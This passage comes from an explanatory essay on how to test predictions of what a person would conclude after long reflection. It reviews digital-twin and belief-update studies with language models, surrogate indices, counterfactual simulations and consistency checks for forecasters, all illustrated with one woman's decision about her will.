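The hierarchical regression was the best method when the training data included all the slow judgments. On estimation, its error was 29 per cent lower than that of always guessing 50 per cent, and 17 per cent lower when most slow judgments were hidden. On fact-checking, the reduction was only 10 per cent. A very knowledgeable model may not predict people well. The forecaster in the third row, which knew every answer and assumed people would be certain of it, did much worse than always guessing 50 per cent, because people were often unsure or wrong.

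However, the study provides little evidence about how well the algorithms predict changes in judgment. For each judgment in the test set, the researchers removed the same person's medium judgment on that question from the training data, and usually the fast one too. The algorithms therefore rarely had the person's starting judgment, and the results include no comparison with a baseline that predicts no change. The same people and questions could also appear in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier than predicting the judgments of someone new.

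Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. The fast and slow judgments were too similar. In the pilot, which used slightly different time limits, people's judgments crossed 50 per cent in at most 13 per cent of cases in any period, and in about 5 per cent in the last. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise, partly because half of the participants answered five questions or fewer. The best method did not use information about who was answering, so there was little that algorithms could learn about individuals from the data.

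It also ignored the content of the questions. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms of the time to learn from the text which ones people would find hard. The answers also carried little information, since people were almost certain about easy questions and stayed near 50 per cent on difficult ones.

Their suggestions included tasks that need more research, many more answers per person, practice questions, and partly subjective judgments, such as book reviews. They had begun a third task of that kind, asking researchers how useful a paper would be for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. A question like Ana's would fit several of these suggestions, because it takes longer than six minutes to think through and people disagree about it for reasons other than differences in knowledge.

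*Predicting Slow Judgments*, Ought's page for the project, also describes the aim of building systems that stay well calibrated in unfamiliar situations, so that they can detect when they need human guidance. This calibration is harder to test than average error, but it matters more for someone whose question nobody in the training data has faced.

### Digital twins

More recent studies give a language model information about a real person and ask it to answer as that person would. Researchers call the result a digital twin. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each participant for two hours, and the participants also completed surveys and experiments. When they answered the survey questions again two weeks later, their answers matched their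 first ones 79.5 per cent of the time. The paper's current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 for most of its simulations.

On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, choosing the most common answer for everyone scored 59.3 per cent. With that as the baseline and 79.5 per cent as the ceiling, the results look like this:

| What the model had | Accuracy | Share of attainable points |
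|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same, plus training on other participants' answers to the target questions (a smaller model) | 75.2% | 79% |

Many twin studies divide accuracy by the retest rate instead. By that measure, the third row scores 92 per cent, but so does much less impressive work. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 per cent.

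The gains also depended on what was being predicted. Participants played five economic games with real stakes, including one in which a player decides how much money to give away. In the games, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and surveys, 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.28 when predicting the sample average every time. The participants' own retest error was 0.21, so there was room to improve. This is discouraging for Ana's question, since deciding how much to give away is more like the games than like most survey items.

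The participants' answers came from new data collection, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. Park and colleagues also withheld the target questions and removed those that substantially overlapped with the interview or with other questions. But participants had stated the answers to about one in ten scored questions in their interviews, and the interviews gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Using that information is a fair way to predict someone's present views. The study doesn't test predictions of reflective verdicts, because the two weeks between surveys included no reflection procedure and changed answers were treated as noise.

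*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) provided a public dataset for similar work, containing 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions over four waves. The first digital twins built from it reached about 72 per cent accuracy, or 88 per cent of the retest rate. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this test did not compare the twins with predictions from demographic facts alone, and that it relied on well-known experiments that might have been in the models' training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, many of them based on unpublished material.

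In these studies, accuracy was 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the length of the scale. A twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83, so even poor forecasts can look respectable:

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Language model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
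| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full twin, with over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The accuracy difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. The correlations do show some benefit from the extra information, but they are low. Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question, which is the relevant comparison for knowing how Ana differs from her neighbour. A correlation across questions for each person can be high even if the model gives everyone the same answers, because some answers are popular with nearly everybody.

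The larger gains that Park and colleagues found may come from the newer model, the interviews, or target questions that resemble the survey answers the model already had. Peng and colleagues' new questions are probably a better guide to performance on an unfamiliar subject, although they too concern people's present answers.

### Predicting changes of opinion

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of what individuals think after reading arguments. In the study, 391 people in the UK gave their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, they then read three Reddit comments and gave their view again on a five-point scale. Six language models predicted the second answer from the same comments and each person's starting view, demographic facts and personality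 scores.

Five of the six models showed no statistically significant bias. That is a weak test, because a model that is one point too high for half of the people and one point too low for the rest has no average bias. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest bias, 0.01 points, but its errors averaged 0.82 points in size, the second largest of the six. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, averaged 0.64. Whether 0.64 is good depends on how far people moved on average, since that distance is the error of a "no change" forecast. The study's main tests compare the models only with one another and with zero bias, so they don't show whether any model beats that forecast.

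Participants often kept their views, but the models predicted more frequent changes, which tended to be smaller than the real ones. The models' rankings of which comments were convincing had almost no correlation with the participants' rankings. When the models had to guess the starting views from demographic facts and personality scores, all six made significantly biased predictions of the final views.

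The participants' answers were new, but the comments were public, and the models may have been trained on them and on other readers' reactions to them. Pohl and colleagues note that such training would make the models look more like people, so it can't explain the failures, though it might explain some of the apparent successes.

A second test used a longer deliberation, a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the age, sex, province, occupation and party of 498 real respondents. The simulated citizens then read summaries of the arguments and debated in groups of six.

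Among real participants who chose a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0 per cent at first, 59.3 per cent after they had studied the material, and 59.2 per cent after three days of deliberation. Initial support in the six models ranged from 29 to 89 per cent, and all of them ended with a majority for halting construction. A forecast of no change from the first survey would have missed the final figure by 2.2 points, while the closest model after the simulated debate missed it by 10 points.

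The debate itself had little to do with how the models' answers changed. When each simulated citizen saw only its own earlier statements, the final shares were within 9 points of those from the debates. Telling the model each respondent's real starting answer brought the final shares closer to the poll, but mostly because the simulated citizens took the side given in that answer.

In this case, the outcome was almost certainly in the training data. When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. Jang and colleagues repeated the test with a fictional plant name, and no model came more than 2 points closer to the real result. A validator can also ask models about the outcome and repeat the test with fictional names, although a model may recognise a case from its other details. The simulation was also much simpler than the real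 event, which had expert presentations, question sessions and moderators, and five facts are too few to describe a person well.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) also combines language models with deliberative polls, but it compares the attitude shifts caused by talking with a model to those caused by deliberation. It doesn't test whether a model can predict anyone's verdict.

The Korean test can't show whether a model would have been right about individuals. Support barely moved during the three days, but as with Savage's principle, many people could have switched in both directions without changing the total much. The organisers released individual answers only from the first survey. To score a forecast for someone like Ana, researchers would need each participant's later answers as well.

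## Extending the test to longer reflection

A model might beat every baseline at predicting what people prefer after a weekend of reflection and still be wrong about what they would prefer after ten years. The experiences that change someone's mind over a weekend, such as a tax briefing, may differ from those that change it over a decade, such as nursing a dying parent. Researchers can extend the test by withholding the results of the longest reflection they have observed from the model, by linking early verdicts to late ones, or by practising on problems whose answers somebody already knows. Each method relies on an assumption that researchers can't check with the test itself.

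### Hiding the longest observation

A *held-out horizon* is the longest period of reflection in the data, whose verdicts researchers hide from the predictor to score its forecast. If participants give verdicts after ten minutes, 100 minutes, ten hours and a weekend, the predictor trains on the first three and forecasts the fourth. Everyone's weekend verdicts must be excluded from the training data, because a model trained on some of them would be forecasting for new people, which is easier than forecasting for a new length of reflection. The researchers then plot the error against the length of reflection, along with the base rate and the noise ceiling, since both may change with time.

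Prediction error can grow quickly as the horizon lengthens. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave language models a report on turn 60 of Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations compete, and asked what would happen 30 to 210 turns later. For nine models, the average error on numerical questions, such as how many cities a civilization would have, was 4.8 times as large at 210 turns as at 30. On yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns to a peak of 0.287, then fell to 0.264 at 210 turns, which is still worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 0.5. Such an uneven curve is hard to extrapolate.

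Calibration also got worse at longer horizons. At the last two, about half of the treasury values fell below the model's 10th percentile, where only about 10 per cent should have.

The table below shows the problem for reflection. All of its figures are invented. Two curves describe the percentage of people who say yes after reflecting for $t$ minutes:

$$
A(t) = 40 + 5\log_{10} t, \qquad B(t) = A(t) - 30\left(1 - e^{-t/T}\right),
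$$

where $T$ is the number of minutes in three years. Curve A gains 5 points each time the reflection becomes ten times as long. Curve B adds a slow process, perhaps a growing concern for family as people age, which eventually takes away 30 points.

| Length of reflection | Observed (invented) | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 46% | 45% | 45% |
| 100 minutes | 49% | 50% | 50% |
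| 10 hours | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| A weekend, held out | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| One year | none | 69% | 60% |
| Ten years | none | 74% | 45% |

The two curves fit the short periods equally well, and both pass the held-out test. Their predictions for the weekend differ by about a twentieth of a percentage point, but at ten years one predicts a large majority for yes and the other a majority for no. As with the two models that agreed on all the short-reflection data, researchers can tell the curves apart only by observing a longer period. For an 80 per cent chance of doing so at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would need about 27,000 people after a month of reflection, but only about 250 after a year.

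A held-out test therefore assumes that nothing new starts to matter after the last observation. Researchers can at least make the test extrapolate by the same proportion as the forecast. Ten years is about 1,800 times as long as a weekend, so the model would train on answers from the first minute and a half and predict those from the rest of the weekend. If it fails, researchers have little reason to trust its ten-year forecast. Success would be only modest evidence, because people spend a weekend of reflection mostly reading and talking, while ten years will probably include illness and bereavement.

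Some researchers have tested long-range forecasts by waiting for the outcomes. *Long range subjective probability* scores experts' forecasts on questions from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and nuclear powers, which nobody could fully settle until 2022. A study of wills could do the same by sealing its forecasts now and asking the participants again in ten years. But unless someone funded free Fridays for participants to reflect throughout those ten years, the study would mostly measure how ordinary life changes their verdicts.

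### The surrogate index

Economists face a similar wait when they want to know how a training programme affects earnings decades later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine early measures, called *surrogates*, into an estimate of the late effect. They need two sets of data, neither of which is complete:

| | Treatment | Early measures | Late outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
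| Trial | known | known | unknown |
| Long-term records | unknown | known | known |

The long-term records show what late outcome $Y$ to expect from people with early measures $s$ and background characteristics $x$. This expected value is the surrogate index:

$$
\mu(s, x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,].
$$

The researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the trial. If $W$ is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for the others, and a coin flip decided who got it, the estimated late effect is

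$$
\tau = E[\,\mu(S, X) \mid W = 1\,] - E[\,\mu(S, X) \mid W = 0\,].
$$

Suppose a trial randomly assigns people either to a ten-year reflection programme of briefings and free Fridays or to ordinary life. After a month, 60 per cent of the reflectors say yes, compared with 40 per cent of the others. In records of an earlier group, 80 per cent of those who said yes after a month also said yes after ten years, as did 30 per cent of those who had said no. The index then predicts that $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 60$ per cent of the reflectors will say yes after ten years, compared with $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 50$ per cent of the others. The predicted effect after ten years is therefore 10 percentage points, half the effect after a month.

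A cruder method is to assume that the whole 20 points will last. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, uses the term "autosurrogate" for estimates that use the early effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as the predicted late effect on the same measure.

The surrogate index requires two assumptions besides random assignment. The *surrogacy* assumption is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures, so once researchers know $S$ and $X$, knowing who received the treatment gives them no further information about $Y$. The *comparability* assumption is that people with the same $S$ and $X$ have the same distribution of late outcomes in the trial as in the records. Athey and colleagues prove that when neither dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome, no amount of data can show that these assumptions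 together are wrong.

Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on a programme whose long-term effects had already been measured. Greater Avenues to Independence was a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work, and a randomized trial had followed participants for nine years. They set aside the long-term outcomes from one site, Riverside, and the treatment assignments from three others. In Riverside, the programme had raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. An index that used only the first six quarters produced an estimate close to this figure, with a standard error 35 per cent smaller.

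This test was hard in one respect, because the people in Riverside differed substantially from those at the other sites before the programme began, and Riverside urged them to take any job they could find while other sites put more emphasis on training. It was easy in another respect, because the late outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, and the six quarters used as surrogates made up a sixth of it. Predicting Ana's verdict after ten years from her verdict after a month lacks this advantage, because the early verdict is not part of the later one.

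Surrogate estimates have a mixed record in other fields. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers waited 18 months to compare surrogate estimates with actual revenue, and after the first month they could not distinguish the two. But across nine long randomized trials in development economics, surrogate estimates fell short of positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, perhaps because the early measures missed some of what the treatments did. All of these tests concern outcomes such as income and employment, and there is little reason to think that opinions about a will would persist in the same way.

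### How a late argument breaks the index

Suppose that in the sixth year, the programme's briefings report that several charities have wasted their bequests. People living ordinary lives never see the report. Among reflectors who said yes after a month, the share who say yes at ten years is now 60 per cent instead of 80. The share for all reflectors is

$$
0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.48,
$$

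compared with 0.50 for the others. Reflection has lowered support by 2 points, although the index predicted that it would raise support by 10. Statisticians call this kind of reversal the *surrogate paradox*. In the example in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), a treatment increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention.

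A life experience breaks the assumption if reflection makes the experience more likely or changes how people respond to it. For example, reflectors might start volunteering at a hospice and change their minds there in the third year. Bereavement is less of a problem if it is equally common in both groups and in the long-term records, and affects everyone's verdict in the same way. It makes individual verdicts harder to predict, but the estimated average effect can still be right.

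The index can also fail without any late event, if the early verdict reflects a lasting, unmeasured trait. Generous people may say yes both after a month and after ten years, which creates a strong link between the two answers in the records. A moving film might get a less generous person to say yes after a month without making her more generous, and the index would overestimate how much of the film's effect lasts. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) and the 2024 paper both develop corrections for such hidden factors.

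Measuring more than one thing early may help. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on an advertisement may predict purchases when the advertisement is informative but not when it is clickbait. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the prediction error. A study of wills could record people's reasons, their confidence and whether they can explain the tax rules, as well as the box they tick.

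Researchers can also calculate how much their estimate depends on surrogacy. Athey and colleagues derive bounds for yes-or-no outcomes that drop surrogacy but keep comparability. With equal groups and the original figures, the true effect at ten years could be anywhere from −30 to 70 points. If researchers can defend a claim weaker than surrogacy, that reflectors and others with the same early verdict differ by at most 10 points at ten years, the range narrows to roughly 0 to 20 points. The late report about charities violates even this claim, because it creates a 20-point difference among those who first said yes.

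More fundamentally, the index can't work until some people have completed the whole procedure. A month into a ten-year programme, most of the treatment has yet to happen, so it can hardly have acted through the first month's measures. The long-term records would need to follow people who kept reflecting under the stated procedure. This seems feasible for Ana's one-year procedure, since one group could complete the year and researchers could then use first-month verdicts to estimate the results for later groups. Athey and colleagues recommend building a "library" of indices that have matched known long-term results. A library for reflection could record which early measures had worked for which kinds of question.

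Without long-term records, the link has to come from judgment. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, the forecasting researcher describes asking experts which early events would signal a later outcome. For instance, they gave a robot finishing an army navigation course by 2020 a likelihood ratio of 2.5 in favour of widespread autonomous robotic warfare by 2025. If experts gave the same ratio to a yes from Ana after one month, even odds of a yes after ten years would become 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.71. But the 2.5 is an expert opinion, and Tetlock did not claim that his experts' ratios were correct.

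### Rehearsals with a hidden answer

Athey and colleagues borrowed the design of their test from the economist Robert LaLonde. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986), LaLonde started with a randomized trial that gave a trustworthy estimate of a job programme's effect. He then replaced the trial's control group with comparison groups from national surveys, as a researcher without a trial would have to do, and applied the standard statistical corrections. Many of the resulting estimates did not match the trial's, sometimes even when the statistical model passed the usual checks.

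Researchers can validate a predictor the same way. Some people choose to spend months thinking about their wills, and a model could be trained on their records. Researchers would then use it to predict the result of a randomized trial of such reflection that was not in its training data. If it predicted a 25-point effect and the trial found 10, the model probably attributed to reflection some differences that already existed between people who choose to reflect and people who don't.

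LaLonde's method needs a real trial. Researchers can also get a known answer by building a simulation that they can run again. Reviews of intelligence failures often include claims about what would have happened, but there had been little research on whether such claims were accurate, according to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*. IARPA funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and its FOCUS programme had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations because nobody can rerun real history.

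One of these was the video game Civilization 5. Tetlock explains that the game has the complexity, chance and path dependence that make the real world hard to understand, but that researchers can find out what would have happened. They can go back to an earlier point, change one decision, let the game continue and compare the result with people's forecasts.

*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes an IARPA-funded competition of this kind. Teams of three learned one of five simulations, then spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions about three changed scenarios. The members studied the background, built a causal model with at least five factors, made a forecast, and revised it after discussing their disagreements. Widmer and colleagues then compared ways of combining the members' forecasts. Averaging each person's earlier and later answers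 worked best, but improved the error score by only 0.0066 over a simple average.

In the same competition, giving extra weight to members who had been accurate about factual outcomes made the team's counterfactual forecasts worse by 0.0019. The difference is tiny and could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the hope that a good record on observable questions shows who to trust on counterfactual ones.

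Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They copied saved Freeciv games, changed one civilization's government or gave it 500 gold, and scored the models' forecasts of what happened next. They also suggest running the same starting position many times with different random events. Researchers could then compare a forecast of 0.7 with how often the event happens across the runs. This would separate a forecaster's mistakes from the world's randomness, but it isn't possible for Ana because her year can't be repeated.

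The method of extrapolation can also be tested. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes Ground Truth, a project run by the US defence research agency DARPA, as an attempt to evaluate social science. Research teams studied four simulated social worlds whose causes were hidden from them. A similar project could simulate people whose verdicts change over ten years of reflection, give researchers only the data from the first weekend, and check whether their method predicts the later verdicts. If the method failed even in simulation, it would be hard to justify using it on real people.

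Success would be harder to interpret, because a simulation contains only what its designers put into it. Tetlock calls it a "leap of faith" that people who reason well about simulated worlds will do better in the real one, and says the ultimate validation would be better counterfactual reasoning when they return to the real world. For a verdict reached after ten years of reflection, there may be no real-world case to test against.

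### Centuries of text

History offers a much longer horizon than any experiment. *ProgressGym* (2024) uses nine centuries of text and 18 language models that represent different historical periods. Its three tasks are following values as they change, predicting how they will change next, and managing the way people and AI systems influence each other's values. The second, PG-Predict, is the closest to a held-out horizon. For example, a method might learn how values changed up to the eighteenth century and then forecast those of the nineteenth.

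Such a back-test is fair only if the forecaster had no access to the result. ProgressGym's historical models began as modern language models and were then trained further on older text, so they may still contain information about what came later. The Ranke-4B models reduce this problem because their developers trained them from scratch on text from before fixed dates, the earliest being 1913. A researcher could use the 1913 model to predict how attitudes to women's suffrage would develop, then compare the prediction with later text. Even then, researchers choose the questions knowing how history turned out, and they may favour the changes that now look most obvious.

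Historical change is also a poor substitute for idealized reflection. New generations had replaced the people of 1800 by 1900, so the texts contain no pairs of starting and final verdicts from the same person. Opinions also changed because of wars, wages, censorship and who could afford to publish, and a reflection procedure would try to exclude some of these influences. A model could predict all these changes correctly and still have learned little about how Ana responds to a good argument.

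It is also hard to tell whether the change was progress, because present-day readers judge the past by present-day values and would probably see progress whichever way values had changed. A forecast of what people came to believe can be scored against the texts without settling this, but a claim that they came to believe it because they had reflected well needs separate evidence.

We also have only one history to check against. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers describe a similar problem in *False Dichotomy Alert*, where they say it may take centuries to find out which forecasters of rare disasters are well calibrated, and even then the evidence will come from "a quirky single run of history." If a method predicts the decline of slavery or duelling, we can't tell whether it identified a change that was bound to happen or got lucky about one that might have gone the other way. These back-tests seem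 most useful for rejecting methods. If a predictor can't beat a forecast of no change over a century of text, its confidence about ten years of reflection deserves little weight.

### Path dependence

Extrapolation assumes that longer reflection would lead Ana to one particular verdict. But her verdict might depend on accidents early in the process, so that two initially identical Anas would settle on different answers. This is called *path dependence*, and a version of an urn puzzle associated with the mathematician George Pólya shows how it can arise.

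A bag contains one card marked "yes" and one marked "no". Each month Ana draws a card at random, has a conversation that favours that side, and puts the card back along with another of the same kind. The extra card represents how people tend to seek out more of what they have just found convincing. The share of yes cards moves around at first and then settles at a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

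Before the first draw, the best possible forecast that yes cards will end up in the majority is 0.5. If seven of the first ten draws are yes, the chance rises to about 0.89. A predictor that starts in the eleventh month could look impressive even though no predictor could have done well at the beginning. Researchers should report scores for predictions made at the start separately from scores for predictions that use verdicts given along the way. They also shouldn't treat a settled answer as proof that Ana would have reached it by another route.

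Defenders of reflection can reply that Ana, unlike a bag of cards, can correct her mistakes. If she has the tax rules wrong, she should discover this whether she meets the solicitor in January or in June. A good procedure also ensures that she hears both sides, however her first conversation goes. This reply is persuasive for mistakes of fact, but weaker for the question of how much she owes strangers compared with her children, because an early experience may affect how she hears every later argument.

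Researchers could test whether early influences last by randomly assigning people to spend the first month with an advocate for charity or an advocate for family, then giving both groups the same full set of briefings for eleven months. Suppose the groups differ by 20 points after the first month. If the gap has shrunk to 2 points by the end of the year, the first advocate's influence has mostly worn off. If it is still 18, forecasters have to allow for early luck, much as they do for order effects. Researchers can use the size of the remaining gap to help decide how wide the predicted distribution of verdicts should be.

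### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives another reason to doubt that more reflection leads to a single verdict. *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Becoming a parent is her best-known example. Paul argues that people without children can't know what being a parent will be like for them, so they can't choose rationally by imagining the two lives and picking the one they would prefer. If they do have a child, they may also come to want things they don't want now.

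Ana already has children, but ten years could include caring for a dying parent or losing her husband. No briefing can fully replace these experiences, and each might change her view of the will. Sobel objects on similar grounds to the idea of a fully informed adviser, who would have to live many incompatible lives. Paul's version of the objection is harder to avoid by requiring less than full information, because an ordinary decade is likely to include a few such experiences.

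One reply, from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is that someone facing a transformative choice can use evidence about people like her to assign probabilities to her possible future preferences. Paul objects that a person who decides this way gives up some authority over her own life, since she sets aside her own perspective in favour of statistics. This is a serious worry about how Ana should decide, but less of one for the predictor, because estimating how often widows change their wills doesn't require knowing what grief is like.

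The predictor needs data from people who have had the experience, and these data are hard to interpret because researchers can't randomly assign bereavement, and people who become carers may have differed from others beforehand.

The prediction should therefore state which experiences the procedure includes. Suppose a predictor gives Ana a 0.8 chance of saying yes after ten years if she has nursed a dying parent and a 0.3 chance if she hasn't, and assigns the two cases equal probability. Its overall forecast is 0.55. Someone deciding what to do with her estate should see all three numbers, because a predictor that gave 0.55 in both cases would produce the same overall forecast.

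## Checks that need no answer: consistency and agreement between forecasters

Ana's overall forecast of 0.55 is the average of two equally likely cases: a chance of 0.8 if she has nursed a dying parent and 0.3 if she hasn't. If the predictor gives 0.65 when asked for the overall chance directly, at least one of its four numbers is wrong. This *consistency check* tests whether a predictor's answers fit together, so it can reveal an error without a known true answer or a ten-year wait.

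### Checks across questions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested this idea on chess in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Chess programs now play too well for people to judge their evaluation of a position, but people can still tell when two evaluations contradict each other. Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the value of some positions, yet it sometimes changed the winning chances given by Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program, by as much as 69 per cent. Such failures were rare, but a search designed to provoke them found up to nine times as many as random sampling, so a validator who tries only a few random rewordings may miss the worst ones.

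Fluri and colleagues then tested language models on questions about the future. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2. GPT-4 strongly contradicted itself on 11 per cent of the pairs in which one question was the negation of the other, and on 59 per cent of the sets of questions that tested Bayes' rule. Prompting it to consider each question together with its opposite cut the negation failures to 3 per cent, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17 per cent.

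Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the list to ten checks and measured them all in the same unit, the profit a trader could make from the contradiction. Suppose a predictor gives a 0.7 chance that Ana ticks yes and a 0.4 chance that she doesn't. A trader who sells a £1 bet on each at those prices collects £1.10 and pays out £1 whatever Ana does. A set of bets that makes money in every case is called a *Dutch book*. Paleka and colleagues imagine a market that adjusts its prices by a logarithmic rule, in which the guaranteed profit from a forecast $p$ and a forecast $p'$ of the opposite is

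$$
-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-p')} + \sqrt{(1-p)p'}\right).
$$

This profit is zero when $p + p' = 1$. For 0.7 and 0.4 it is 0.011, just above the 0.01 they count as a failure. For 0.95 and 0.15, which also add up to 1.1, it is 0.030, because the rule penalizes errors more heavily near 0 and 1. The profit serves only as a measure of inconsistency, so it doesn't matter that nobody could collect on a bet about a year Ana never has.

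These checks are easy to apply to the wrong sentences. A predictor should give the same probability to two descriptions of one event, such as "Ana ticks yes" and "Ana marks the yes box". It may give different probabilities for two wordings of the question on Ana's form, because real people contradict themselves, as the framing effect in the disease problem showed, and a good predictor should reproduce such effects. The opposite of "Ana ticks yes" is "Ana does not tick yes", which includes ticking the box for no settled answer.

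### Does consistency go with accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues compared their measure with forecasters' Brier scores on questions whose answers had since become known. The forecasters were language models from 2024, used in different ways. In this table, a high correlation means that the forecasters with more contradictions were also less accurate:

| Check | What must hold for Ana | Correlation, forecasting-site questions | Correlation, news questions |
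|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that she ticks yes and that she doesn't add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two descriptions of one event get the same chance | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | Leaving at least a quarter is no less likely than leaving at least half | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | A 0.5 chance of nursing a parent, times a 0.8 chance of yes if she does, is a 0.4 chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
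| Expected evidence | The chances with and without nursing a parent average to 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | All of the above and five more | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Of the five checks shown separately, the conditional check did best on both sets of questions. The expected-evidence check from Ana's opening example was nearly useless by this measure, although a different measure of inconsistency raised its correlation on the forecasting-site questions to 0.77. Such large variation suggests that no single check is reliable enough to use alone. Part of the overall correlation also reflects the models' general ability. Their error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

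Newer models make fewer elementary mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested correctly handled questions about mutually exclusive events and about events where one contains the other. But models still contradict themselves on larger sets of related questions. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked 14 related questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session. They calculated the largest profit per unit staked that a trader could guarantee from each model's answers. It ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, which is like giving an event and its opposite chances that add up to 1.004 and 1.4 respectively.

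Contradictions increased when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make them ten times as large. A forecast for Ana would involve a long description of her life, much of it irrelevant to the will, which seems likely to cause similar contradictions. Andrews and Sarkar also found that more consistent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some models' training data may have included the actual returns.

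All these correlations come from questions with known answers. Using them to judge forecasts of reflective verdicts assumes that the link between consistency and accuracy is the same for those forecasts, which no one has tested.

### Removing the contradictions

If inconsistent forecasters are usually less accurate, making a forecaster consistent might improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this by changing a model's forecasts to the consistent values that a profit-seeking trader would move them to. The new forecasts did better on the consistency checks used to adjust them, but they did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate.

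Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several ways of correcting a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "at least" relations |
|---|---|---|
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile the forecasts | 4.0% worse | −100% |
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | 2.8% better | −100% |
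| Average ten runs of the forecaster | 6.6% better | −53% |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts and the reasoning behind them | 9.3% better | −83% |

The first method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The last method produced the most accurate forecasts, but it lost most of its advantage when Yuan and colleagues withheld the forecaster's reasoning. They also trained the reconciling model partly on the outcomes of past questions, so its success doesn't show that consistency alone improves accuracy.

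Training a predictor for accuracy may improve its consistency more than the reverse. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small model on about 52,000 questions with known outcomes. Its inconsistency on questions running to 2028 fell by 44 per cent on Paleka and colleagues' trading measure and by 19 per cent on the alternative measure. A developer could presumably train a predictor on the recorded verdicts of people who did reflect, then see whether its forecasts for Ana contradict each other less. A drop in contradictions would be more encouraging there than the same drop in a predictor trained to pass the checks.

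### Consistency over time

Ana's verdict may change predictably during her year. If the tax briefing moves most people from no to yes, a predictor should expect it to move her too, and its forecast of her final verdict should already allow for this. If the predictor gives 0.5 today and will give 0.6 next month whatever happens, it should give 0.6 now. More generally, today's forecast of the final verdict should equal the forecast the predictor expects, on average, to give after the next stage of reflection. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

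Anyone can test this today by asking the predictor about hypothetical first months. Suppose it gives Ana a 0.6 chance of saying yes after one month. If she does, it gives her a 0.85 chance of a final yes, and otherwise 0.4. The average is

$$
0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.67,
$$

so a forecast of 0.7 today is slightly too high, or one of the other three figures is off.

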